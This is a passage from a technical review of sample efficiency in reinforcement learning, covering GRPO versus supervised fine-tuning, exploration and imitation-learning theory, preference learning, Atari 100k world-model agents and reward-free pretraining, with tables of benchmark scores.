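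Training a model to copy its own successful answers token by token often works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it provides a signal at every token. This is a less persuasive argument that bits per token don't matter, because the answers contain little that is new to the model that wrote them. The new information is which answers passed, and that is still at most one bit per attempt on average.

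In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained identical adapters on 2,000 three-digit additions, some by supervised learning and some by GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each against the group's average. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy, but the supervised adapters stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples and the GRPO adapters about 57. If anything, the extra bits in the supervised adapters were memorised examples of little use for new sums.

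The same study also found a case where reinforcement learning does fall short. Tan and colleagues planted secret codes in the training data that a model could not work out from the question. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times, at most ten of the model's 1,536 guesses at it were correct. It never guessed an eight-digit code correctly. In the addition task, by contrast, the model was already right 77% of the time before training, so GRPO could repeatedly reinforce complete correct answers. The one-bit limit therefore matters most for answers the model would almost never produce by itself.

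Bit counts also don't predict which method will work better on a given task. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained models to write and repair programs that come with machine-checked proofs. Supervised training on finished proofs, which carry far more bits than a verdict, left the model worse than no training did. The paper's explanation is that a finished proof doesn't show what to try when the current attempt is failing. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the reverse on a benchmark about diagnosing failed training runs. On the harder problems, 1,200 demonstrations brought the model to 0.785, while 15 updates of GRPO moved it only from 0.311 to 0.314. Fifteen updates is a short run, so more GRPO training might have helped. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open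 question when right-or-wrong rewards are enough and when a learner needs richer supervision.

### Getting the first successes

In practice, how much GRPO can learn depends on how often the starting policy succeeds. GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers, so a group in which every answer fails or every answer succeeds provides no training signal. With eight answers per problem and a pass rate of 1%, about 92% of groups fail completely. At a pass rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups provide no signal.

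This helps explain why agents that learn Atari games from scratch need so many more steps than people do. They have to learn to see, move and score from the same limited reward signal, whereas a person starts with most of these skills. A pretrained language model is more like the person, because it often needs only a small change in behaviour and succeeds often enough at the start to learn that change from rewards.

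Graded rewards can also help an agent start learning when all its attempts fail. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* compared two versions of a reward. One gave credit for each part of a proof that checked out, so it could still rank a group of failed attempts. The other gave 1 for a complete success and 0 otherwise. With the same number of training steps and episodes, the graded reward led to 93.5% success at writing code, compared with 71.0% for the all-or-nothing reward. On repairing proofs, the success rates were much closer, at 76.7% and 75.2%. A proof checker provides a natural measure of partial success, which many other tasks lack.

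Demonstrations can raise the pass rate before reinforcement learning starts, but they may leave less to learn from rewards. Sagtani and Garg found that reinforcement learning after supervised training added only modest gains. Most of the remaining mistakes appeared in every answer the model gave to a problem, so there were few differences between answers to learn from.

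## What has been proved about learning with and without a teacher?

Suppose an agent has to open a lock by pressing one of two buttons at each of ten steps. It receives a reward of 1 if all ten presses are right and 0 otherwise. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sequences, so an agent that presses buttons at random needs 1,024 episodes on average to open the lock. If a person opens the lock once while the agent records the presses, the agent can repeat them and succeed in every episode from the first.

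Theorists call this problem the combination lock. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that random play on a lock with H steps takes at least 2^H episodes on average to find the reward, which is more than a quadrillion episodes for 50 steps. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the future reward of each action, does no better if it explores at random. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) points out that every reward is zero until the agent happens on the right sequence, so estimates that start at zero do not change before then.

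### When exploration needs no teacher

Even without a demonstration, an agent can avoid needing so many episodes. Suppose the lock has a light that goes out after the first wrong press and stays out for the rest of the episode. The agent can now learn one step at a time, because when the light goes out, the other button is right, and the agent presses that one in the next episode. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), an agent with this kind of information needs at most N episodes for a problem with N steps, and (N + 1)/2 on average. For the ten-step lock, that is at most 10 episodes and 5.5 on average.

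This agent knows beforehand that the light never comes back on. An agent without that knowledge can use optimism, assuming that an unfamiliar action leads to high reward until it has tried the action often enough to know better. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that the amount of experience needed to learn this way grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps. The exponential growth therefore comes from exploring at random and isn't inherent to reinforcement learning. Even random exploration is efficient in some environments, and *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies several structural properties that make it efficient.

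Some problems take exponentially many episodes whatever the method. Without the light, each episode tests only one sequence, so even an agent that never repeats a failed sequence needs about 512 episodes on average. Seeing the state doesn't help if every sequence of presses leads to a different place and only one of the 1,024 end points has a reward, because the agent gets no information along the way about which branch to take. The number of states doubles with each step, so a bound that is polynomial in the number of states is still exponential in the number of steps. A teacher saves the most episodes in problems like these, where the agent sees no sign of progress before the end.

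### Preparing for any reward

For problems small enough to list every state, theorists know fairly exactly how many episodes an agent needs. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and ε the tolerable shortfall in total reward, with at most 1 point per step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning to maximise one known reward takes

H²SA / ε² episodes.

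The power of H rises to 3 if the same action can have different effects at different steps.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much more data an agent needs if it must collect all of it before learning the reward. Their algorithm takes each state in turn, sets a reward for reaching it, and learns a policy that reaches it as reliably as possible. It then collects data with a mixture of these policies, estimates where each action leads, and plans for whatever reward it is later given. It can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they hardly affect the total reward.

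They proved that this takes at most about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, and that no method can do it in fewer than about H²S²A/ε². *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later algorithm reached the lower figure. Being ready for any reward therefore multiplies the number of episodes by S. With one known reward, the agent only has to estimate how much reward lies ahead after each action. To be ready for any reward, it has to know how likely each action is to lead to each state, because the reward could later be attached to any group of states.

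With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 1, the formulas give 40,000 episodes for one known reward and 4 million for any reward. Exploring without a reward would therefore save episodes only if the agent later learned more than about 100 tasks. But the lower bound applies only if the agent has to be ready for every possible reward. For N rewards fixed in advance, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a bound of H³SA log(N)/ε², without the extra S. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) makes the claim in its title for linear problems, where known features describe both the rewards and the effects of actions.

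### Copying an expert

In behaviour cloning, the agent uses supervised learning to predict what an expert did in each recorded state. After a mistake, it can reach states that the recordings don't cover, like the car in Barto and Dietterich's driving example. Suppose a cloned policy errs on 0.1% of steps, and earns 1 point per step until its first error and nothing from then on. On average, it loses 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 points over 200. If it could recover after one step, it would lose only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

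DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, teaches the agent to recover from its mistakes. The agent acts, an expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the agent retrains on all the labels so far. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives the standard comparison, in which, for a fixed error rate per step, the loss grows with the square of the episode length under cloning but only linearly under DAgger. *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that DAgger's bounds assume the agent can reach a low error in the states it visits and don't guarantee good performance from limited data.

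DAgger's advantage also depends on how forgiving the task is. Let μ be the most total reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a road with wide verges, μ is small and DAgger's guarantee is much better than the standard one for cloning. In the combination lock, one wrong press loses everything and the advantage disappears. AggreVaTe and its neural-network version, AggreVaTeD, use more detailed feedback, namely how much total reward would follow each action if the expert then took over. That lets the agent tell a harmless slip from a disastrous one, but a person would find such numbers much harder to supply than the right action. AggreVaTe's guarantee is similar to DAgger's, according to Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

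Foster and colleagues also found that the standard analysis is too pessimistic about cloning. They train the policy with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use and which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. As long as a policy has matched the expert at every step, it is still in states that the expert visits, so the demonstrations can teach it to avoid its first mistake. Longer demonstrations also contain more examples. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the loss is at most proportional to

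R log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n the number of demonstrations. Episode length matters only if it raises R. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward held to the same scale, longer episodes did not increase the loss.

They also proved that no interactive method can improve on this bound in general, even if every mistake is easy to correct. Interaction can help if the agent learns a separate policy for each step, but almost all practical systems use one network for every step.

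### Paying for each label

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts the individual steps an expert labels, rather than whole episodes as in the previous result. Its method runs the current policy, asks the expert to label one randomly chosen state from the episode, and updates the policy immediately. In the table, the maximum reward is 1 per step, and every formula is multiplied by log|Π|/ε. The figures in brackets omit that factor and use H = 100 and μ = 2.

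| Method | Steps the expert labels | Episodes the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, standard analysis | H³ (1,000,000) | None |
| Cloning, logarithmic loss | H² (10,000) | None |
| DAgger, whole episodes | μH² (20,000) | μH (200) |
| One question per episode | μH (200) | μH (200) |

In this example, asking single questions requires one-fiftieth as many labels as the best cloning guarantee. It would therefore be worthwhile as long as answering a question took less than 50 times as long as demonstrating a step. But the agent has to run an episode for every question, and Li and Zhang don't count those episodes, which take time on a physical robot.

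In tests on four simulated robots, the interactive method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier tasks. The experts were trained networks, so the tests did not capture the effects of human fatigue or hesitation.

Demonstrations and questions can also work better together than either alone. Li and Zhang construct a problem in which an expert walks along the edge of a cliff and sometimes steps down to a safe slope. A wrong step on the edge is fatal, and a wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area. Demonstrations don't show how to leave the rest area, because the expert never goes there. A beginner that relies on questions alone keeps falling off the cliff before it can ask about much of the path. With S states, cloning can fail even with on the order of S demonstrations, and questions alone can fail even with on the order of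 HS questions. Together, about S/H demonstrations and a few questions are enough.

The example was designed to favour combining demonstrations with questions. On the simulated robots, the combination did about as well as questions alone when both kinds of label cost the same, and better when an answer cost twice as much as a demonstrated step.

Interaction has another advantage when the learner's network is too small to reproduce the expert's policy. An expert may choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, and it can be easier for a small network to learn that they are equally good than to reproduce the choices. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner able to represent only the value of the expert's actions can match the expert if it can query the expert for the right action in states it reaches itself. With recordings alone,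 the data it needs can grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. In their tests, the new method beat both cloning and DAgger, with the largest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, halving the tolerable shortfall multiplies the number of queries needed for the guarantee by 16.

### When actions are continuous

The better guarantee for cloning requires the agent to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. An agent choosing between two buttons can do this, but a robot that should turn a joint by 12.3 degrees will always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that such small errors can grow exponentially with episode length, even when the expert is smooth and predictable and the robot would recover from disturbances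 on its own.

The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations contain too little data to tell apart. A policy that copies the expert well on one system can destabilise the other. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies. An algorithm that learns only from recordings can't avoid the problem if its policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state and adds at most a fixed amount of random noise.

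More elaborate policies can avoid this result. In the same simulation, the error grew much less when the policy fixed its next four or eight actions at once, a technique called action chunking. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable by itself, like a pole balanced on a fingertip, no policy learned from recordings alone is guaranteed to avoid exponential growth in error.

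### Learning from comparisons

When people compare two attempts at a task, theorists usually assume that the probability of preferring the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards the person has in mind for the two attempts and σ is the link function. With the common logistic link, a person prefers the better attempt 73% of the time when its reward is 1 point higher, and 99.3% of the time when it is 5 points higher.

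Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show how to run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on such answers. Their method keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far. If these functions roughly agree on a new piece of behaviour, the agent uses their score. If they disagree, it asks a person to compare the behaviour with a fixed reference. The agent needs no more episodes than with a known reward, H³SA/ε² in a small problem whose dynamics may change from step to step. It also needs up to about

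H²S²A² / (α²ε²) comparisons,

where α is the smallest slope of the link function.

The number of comparisons doesn't depend on how many episodes the algorithm runs, but it can still be very large. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps, the formula allows at least 640 comparisons per episode, because the slope of a logistic link is never more than 1/4. These are upper bounds, and Wang and colleagues give a more specialised method that needs fewer comparisons in some settings. Their method also repeats the same comparison many times and treats the answers as independent, although a person would probably give the same answer again.

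They also proved that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the link function is unknown, or if people always choose the better option. Perfectly consistent answers show the order of the outcomes but not the size of the differences, so an agent can't tell whether a certain mediocre result is better than an even chance of an excellent or a terrible one.

People can make all their comparisons after the agent has explored, instead of waiting while it explores. In *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues let the agent explore without a reward, choose informative pairs of episodes, and then ask people about all the pairs at once. This takes about κ²d²/ε² comparisons, leaving out factors that depend on episode length, where d is the number of features that describe the reward and κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link function. If a few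 features are enough to describe the reward, the number of comparisons doesn't depend on the number of states, though the amount of exploration does.

But κ grows exponentially with the largest possible reward for an episode, because nearly everyone prefers a much better episode, so their answers barely show how much better it is. κ is about 5 if the largest reward is 1 point and about 22,000 if it is 10. Zhan and colleagues avoid some of this growth by having people compare two actions in the same state. The growth is then exponential in how much reward a single action can lose, which, like μ for DAgger, is small in forgiving tasks.

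Du, Winnick and colleagues explain in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) why comparisons can be a tiny share of an agent's experience. The agent learns a reward model from people's comparisons, then uses that model to improve its policy many times. In simulations with 50, 100 and 200 improvement steps per reward model, comparisons made up 0.96%, 0.49% and 0.25% of the samples. Each simulation used 50 rounds of 2,500 comparisons, so the share fell because the agent practised more. A low percentage therefore doesn't by itself mean that people did less work.

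### From small problems to neural networks

Formulas that contain S, the number of states, are useless for an agent that sees images. A grid of 64 by 64 black and white cells can show 2^4,096 different pictures, and most of them will never appear twice. Theorists therefore replace S with a measure of how complicated the learner's predictions can be. Zhang and colleagues prove such a bound for reward-free exploration, but they have to assume that the learner can exactly represent the result of looking one step ahead from any value function. Nobody can check this assumption for a large neural network. Some competing methods with similar guarantees have no known efficient implementation.

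The imitation bounds, like the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues, are useful only for very small updates. With the constants Foster and colleagues prove, an adapter with 3 million 16-bit weights would need more than 260 million demonstrations before the bound guaranteed anything, though in practice networks often learn from far fewer.

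## How few steps do agents need when they learn from their own predictions?

EfficientZero, the agent introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), reached a mean human-normalised score of 194% and a median of 109% on the games of Atari 100k after two hours of play per game. DQN, an early agent, scored 220% and 96% on the same games after about 38 days of play per game. EfficientZero had no demonstrations or corrections, only the game's score. Agents of this kind save steps by replaying stored experience, learning to predict their own future observations, and practising or planning in a learned model of the game.

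### Replaying stored steps

Most of these agents estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. For a stored step with reward r and next state s′, an update moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose an agent scores its first point on the tenth step of an episode. The first update credits only the tenth action. Once the estimated value of that action has risen, an update on the ninth step can give some credit to the ninth action, and so on. An agent that used each step once, in order, and then discarded it would need ten such episodes to credit the first action, while an agent with a replay buffer can do so from one episode by reusing the stored steps.

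The replay ratio, which Rybkin and colleagues call σ, is the number of network updates per environment step. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) gives a ratio of 0.25 for DQN and 8 for the best version of BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), an agent from 2023. At those ratios, over 100,000 steps, DQN makes 25,000 updates and BBF makes 800,000.

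Heavy replay favours early experience. If an agent makes eight updates per step, each on 32 steps drawn at random from everything it has stored so far, then by the end of the run it will have trained about 1,180 times on the thousandth step, near the start, but only about 180 times on the step at the halfway point. The network can overfit to what it saw while it was playing badly, and then struggle to learn from better play. BBF counters this by periodically resetting part of its network while keeping the stored steps, so the reset part learns from early and recent steps together. This takes extra computation but no extra steps in the game.

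### Predicting the next observation

A reward is a single number, and in many games it is zero on most steps. An auxiliary loss gives the network something else to learn from. In Self-Predictive Representations (SPR, 2020), an encoder turns each image into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises it. Another network uses the latent state and the agent's action to predict the latent state of the next image. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between this prediction and what the encoder produces from the real next image. This gives the agent something to learn from at every step, even when the reward is zero.

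The encoder could make every prediction correct by giving all images the same latent state, but that state would be useless. EfficientZero, which uses a similar loss, guards against this by treating the real next state as a fixed target, so training moves only the prediction.

When Ye and colleagues removed this loss from EfficientZero, the mean fell from 194% to 88% and the median from 109% to 34%. They also trained a separate network to turn the agent's predicted latent states back into pictures. The network recovered the basic scene only when the agent had trained with the loss.

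The benefit seems to be smaller for agents that don't plan with their predictions. SPR uses its predictions only to train the encoder, whereas EfficientZero also uses them to choose moves. In tests by Liu, Liang and colleagues, SPR averaged 65%, compared with 54% for an enhanced version of Rainbow, the method SPR builds on.

### One cycle of a Dreamer-type agent

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn to play inside a world model. *DyMoDreamer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this learning cycle for its own version, which closely follows DreamerV3.

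1. The agent plays the real game with its current policy. It stores each image, action and reward, and whether the episode continued.
2. It fits the world model to stored sequences. An encoder compresses each image into 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which can hold at most 160 bits. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the episode. From this summary, the model predicts the next compressed image. It also learns to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the picture.
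3. It practises in imagination. Starting from a stored moment, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, and the policy picks again, for 15 steps in DreamerV3. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward to expect after that. The agent then makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic expected.
4. It returns to the real game with the improved policy. The new policy reaches situations that the model has rarely or never seen, and the new data correct the model there.

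The main part of the loss in the second stage is

L = L_pred + 0.5 L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep.

L_pred trains the model to predict the image, the reward and whether the episode has ended. L_dyn trains the model to predict the encoder's output, and L_rep trains the encoder to produce output that is easier to predict. When L_dyn or L_rep falls below a fixed threshold, it stops affecting training, so further updates reduce only the remaining losses.

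The model's errors limit how useful imagined practice can be. If the model had a 2% chance of losing track of the ball at each step, it would do so in about 26% of 15-step sequences. A policy can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, collecting imagined rewards that the real game never gives.

Before each move in the real game, EfficientZero plans by trying several sequences of actions in its model and picking a move based on the results. It then trains its policy to imitate the outcome of this search.

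### Atari 100k scores from 2019 to 2026

The table gives human-normalised scores after 100,000 steps per game. The scores for SimPLe and SPR come from Ye and colleagues, and the scores for BBF, DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2 come from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) report the scores for DIAMOND and their own agent, EASimulus, in *From Observations to Events*.

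| Agent | Year | Main technique | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Practice in predicted video | 44% | 14% |
| SPR | 2020 | Prediction loss without imagined practice | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Search in a learned model | 194% | 109% |
| BBF | 2023 | Large network, heavy replay and resets | 225% | 92% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Practice in a compressed world model | 112% | 49% |
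| DIAMOND | 2024 | Practice in a model that draws detailed frames | 146% | 37% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Improved search and value estimates | 243% | 129% |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | Dreamer with extra input for moving objects | 157% | 71% |
| EASimulus | 2026 | World model that also predicts where the image will change | 182% | 77% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because published figures for the same agent vary. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) gives SimPLe a mean of 33% and a median of 13%, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues give DreamerV3 a mean of 125%. Wang, Liu and colleagues report a mean of 243% and a median of 129% for EfficientZero V2, but the game scores they list work out to 268% and 123%.

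The two newest agents concentrate on movement. A world model trained to reproduce the whole screen can use most of its capacity on the background and miss a ball one pixel wide. DyMoDreamer compares each frame with the one before, blanks out everything except the changed pixels and their surroundings, and passes the result to a second encoder. EASimulus learns to predict which parts of the screen will change. Its interquartile mean of 1.004 is just above the human reference, but EfficientZero V2 still has the higher mean and median. Peng, Li and colleagues left agents that use search out of their comparison, and note that adding it to their method is possible but would require more computation.

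The gains are very uneven across games. DyMoDreamer's mean score is 156.6%, but its median is 71.3%, so it scored 71.3% or less on at least half of the 26 games. EASimulus beat the human reference on 12 games, and nearly half of its total normalised score came from Breakout, Boxing and Krull. Much of the apparent progress since 2021 therefore comes from higher scores on games that agents already played better than people.

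### What the saved steps require in compute

An agent can take days to learn from two hours of play. In *JEDI* (2026), Lim, Shah and colleagues list training times for one run on one game with an A100 graphics card, ranging from 7 hours for STORM, a world-model agent built on a transformer, to 98 for DIAMOND and 168 for IRIS, which represents each image as a series of tokens. At 98 hours per run, testing DIAMOND on all 26 games with five seeds would keep one card busy for about 530 days. JEDI predicts in a compressed latent space instead of drawing frames, which cuts the time to 38 hours with a similar mean score. More recent agents aren't always slower, as DyMoDreamer needs about 5.5 hours, though on a different card, the RTX 4090.

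Feigenbaum and colleagues tested what extra computation can add to BBF. They used a replay ratio of 2 because they lacked the compute for 8, and ran five seeds per game.

| Version | Weights | Interquartile mean | Compute relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF with a wider network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14 |
| Five BBF networks that average their estimates | 195 million | 0.96 | 8 |

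The wider network did worse, probably because it overfitted to so little data. Averaging five separate estimates helped because it cancels some of their errors, but the group of five beat plain BBF on only 15 of the 26 games.

The advantage of sample-efficient agents shrinks as the number of steps grows. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the gap between EfficientZero V2 and other agents narrowed as they all received more data.

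### Games where rewards are rare

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road and scores a point only when it reaches the other side. Random play scores 0.0. A world model trained on these scoreless episodes will predict no reward for any action, so practice inside the model can't improve the policy, even if the model predicts the game's images accurately.

EfficientZero V2, which has the highest mean and median in the table, scored 0.0 on Freeway, against 29.6 for the human reference. In tests by Peng, Li and colleagues, DreamerV3 averaged 9.5 on Freeway. Adding their prediction of changes raised DreamerV3's mean over all 26 games, but it then scored 0.0 on Freeway. Another agent, Simulus, scored 32.4 with the same addition and 31.2 without it. Better prediction therefore doesn't seem to explain why some agents succeed on Freeway. More likely, the successful agents happened to cross the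 road early in training and then had a reward to learn from.

In other games, a few points are easy to get, but the rest require long sequences of actions. In Private Eye, the human reference scored 69,571, and none of the agents that Peng, Li and colleagues compared scored above 115. EASimulus reached about 3% of the human level in Seaquest. Atari 100k may understate the problem, since Feigenbaum and colleagues describe its 26 games as not needing advanced exploration or memory.

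### Larger models and models shared between games

Kim trained world models of different sizes on recordings of an expert program. When a model learned only one game, a larger model sometimes predicted better and sometimes worse. Once a model trained on all 26 games together was big enough to fit the training data, making it larger improved its predictions on every game.

Sharing a model between games has so far reduced memory use more than the number of steps needed. In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on all 26 games. It reached a mean score of 110.4%, compared with 114.2% for 26 separate STORM agents that used twice as many weights in total.

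Games can also interfere with one another when a single agent learns them together. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained one agent on eight games. It mastered Pong, but its scores in Seaquest and Chopper Command rose at first and then collapsed, while a growing share of its neurons became inactive. The researchers attribute this to easy games dominating the updates to the shared network. Sending different games through different parts of the network largely prevented the collapse, and the agent then matched agents trained on one game each. On a separate set of simulated movement tasks, they stopped collecting data for tasks the agent had already solved and added capacity for the others, which cut total steps by 28.5% with nearly the same performance.

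### How quickly people learn a new game

The Atari percentages compare agents with human players whom Lu and colleagues describe as professionals. Ye and colleagues note that these players had about two hours to get used to each game. A score of 100% therefore means that the agent matched a skilled player after a similar amount of play, but it doesn't show how fast either learned.

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied people's first attempts at simple grid games whose rules they had to discover. Each of 32 adults played six games, with nine levels per game and one minute per level. They solved 75% of the levels. Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, solved 28%, even though it trained separately on each level with 100,000 network updates. Double DQN and EfficientZero V2 both needed orders of magnitude more steps than people to win a level for the first time.

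EfficientZero V2 was slower than people mainly at working out how to win. Once it had learned a level, it needed a median of 40 steps to win again, compared with 32 for people and 189 for Double DQN.

Agents that started with relevant knowledge came much closer to people. EMPA, a program that starts with a built-in vocabulary of possible game rules and tests them against what happens on the screen, solved 64% of levels. The best of eight pretrained language models solved 65%, and most of the eight were closer than EMPA to the human pattern in how many steps they took to a first win. Both the people and the language models saw plain coloured objects without names, so they could not recognise a key or a door. More general knowledge probably helped them instead, for example that objects can block, chase or be collected.

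This makes prior knowledge a likely source of much of the human advantage, but the experiment doesn't measure what share it explains. The language models received the positions of objects as text, so they did not have to learn to recognize them in images, and their instructions included general hints about grid games. They also reason differently from EfficientZero V2.

General knowledge helps less when a game depends on timing. *AtariBench* (2026) tested pretrained models that can read images against agents trained by reinforcement learning on one Atari game each. In 30-second tests, the specialised agents came first in 14 of 16 games, though they had trained without the 100,000-step limit.

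## Does practice without any reward save steps later?

Practice without a task reward can greatly reduce the number of steps an agent needs once the reward appears. Whether it also reduces the total, including practice steps, depends mainly on how many tasks the same practice can be used for. During practice the agent pursues an intrinsic reward, so it can learn even in a game like Freeway, where it may never score a point by chance.

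### Three kinds of intrinsic reward

Curiosity methods reward an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. Let z_t be a summary of the observation at step t, a_t the action, and g a network that predicts the next summary. The intrinsic reward is proportional to the prediction error,

‖g(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖².

An agent rewarded for prediction error could get stuck watching a television showing random static, because its error would never fall. The Disagreement method avoids this by training several predictors and using the variance of their predictions as the reward. After enough static, the predictors all settle on the same average picture, so the variance falls even though the error stays high. Plan2Explore (2020) applies the same idea inside a world model, so the agent can search for uncertain situations in simulation before visiting them.

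Coverage methods reward an agent for spreading its visits widely, which raises the entropy of the states it visits. One such method, APT, uses a reward proportional to

Σ_j log ‖z_t − z_j‖,

where the sum covers the nearest neighbours of z_t in a random sample of stored observations. If even the nearest neighbours are far away, the agent has rarely been there. PEBBLE, a method that learns from human comparisons, starts with practice of this kind so that people have varied behaviour to compare.

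Skill-discovery methods give the agent a random skill number w and train a second network, the discriminator q, to guess w from what the agent does. In the method DIAYN, the reward is, up to a constant,

log q(w | z_t).

This raises the mutual information between skill and observation, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. With 16 equally likely skills, the mutual information is 4 bits if the observation always identifies the skill and zero if all the skills produce the same observations. The skills don't have to be useful, since a robot could earn the full reward by lying on the floor in 16 distinguishable positions.

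### The Unsupervised RL Benchmark

Laskin and colleagues compared eight such methods on their benchmark, which has three simulated bodies.

| Body | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Walker, with two legs, moving in a vertical plane | Stand, walk, flip, run |
| Quadruped, with four legs, moving in three dimensions | Stand, walk, jump, run |
| Jaco, a robot arm with six joints and a three-fingered gripper | Reach a target at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right |

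An agent first practises with one body without any reward. Copies saved after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps then each train for 100,000 steps with the reward for one task. The final score is a percentage of what a supervised agent achieves after 2 million steps on that task alone. The benchmark counts frames as steps, and agents that learn from images repeat each action for two frames, so they make 1 million decisions in 2 million frames.

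None of the eight methods matched the supervised agents on most tasks, and the best reached 40–70% of the supervised agents' scores. When agents received exact readings of the body's position and movement, starting from random weights worked about as well as most kinds of pretraining. Most methods lost another 20–50% when learning from images. The skill-discovery methods generally did worst.

Longer reward-free practice didn't reliably help either. In nine of 18 comparisons, scores stayed level or fell as practice grew longer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that language models trained on intrinsic rewards similarly improved at first and then got worse.

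### Why a world model transfers

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) greatly improved the results from images by combining reward-free practice with a world model.

| Agent | World model | Reward-free practice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | None | 17.7% |
| DreamerV2 | Yes | None | 28.2% |
| Disagreement, one of the benchmark's original eight methods | No | 2 million frames | 39.0% |
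| Plan2Explore | Yes | 2 million frames | 76.6% |
| Final method | Yes | 2 million frames | 93.6% |

Reward-free practice added about 21 points without a world model and 48 with one. Disagreement's 39.0% is relative to supervised DrQ-v2 agents, while the final method's score is relative to supervised Dreamer agents. This difference in baseline hardly matters, because Disagreement would score about 38% relative to the Dreamer agents.

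A world model predicts what happens after an action, and the same physics governs a walker's legs whether its task is to stand or to run. But during practice the critic learns to estimate how much novelty the agent will encounter, which is a poor guide to how much reward it will get for walking. In tests by Rajeswar and colleagues, keeping the pretrained critic consistently made results worse, so the final method discards it and trains a new one.

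The pretrained policy helped in some tasks and hurt in others. It gave the walker and quadruped a useful start because they receive some reward for almost any progress. The Jaco arm gets a reward only near its target, and a policy trained to seek novelty tended to swing the arm far from the target. The final method therefore keeps the policy only for the walker and quadruped.

Choosing which parts to keep raised Plan2Explore's score from 76.6% to 83.1%, and planning each action in the world model raised it to 88.9%. Switching to a different curiosity reward then raised it to 93.6%. The new reward measures how much each new observation changes the model's estimate of the current state.

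The final method fell well short of the supervised Dreamer agent on some tasks, but scores above 100% on others partly made up for this in the average. It scored 596 points against Dreamer's 724 on the walker's run and 642 against 904 on the quadruped's run. On the walker's flip, it scored 938 against 778.

### How many tasks justify the practice?

Suppose an agent has to learn n tasks with the same body. Reward-free practice takes 2 million steps once, and each task then takes 100,000 more, for a total of (2 + 0.1n) million steps. Training a separate agent for each task takes 2n million steps.

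| Tasks | Shared reward-free practice | Separate training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | 2 million |
| 2 | 2.2 million | 4 million |
| 4 | 2.4 million | 8 million |

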